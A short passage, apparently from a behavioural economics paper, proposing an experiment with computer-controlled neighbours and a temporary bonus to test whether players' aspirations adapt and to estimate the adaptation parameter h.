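These experiments recorded what people did and earned, but did not measure or try to change the payoff people considered good enough. A direct test would have to vary payoffs while keeping the neighbours' behaviour the same. For example, computer-controlled neighbours could treat everyone identically while half of the players received a bonus in each of the first 30 rounds. If aspirations adapt, those players should be more dissatisfied than the others once the bonus stops, even though their neighbours cooperate as much as before. Players who respond only to their neighbours' behaviour should not react to losing the bonus. The time it took for the difference between the groups to disappear would give an estimate of h.
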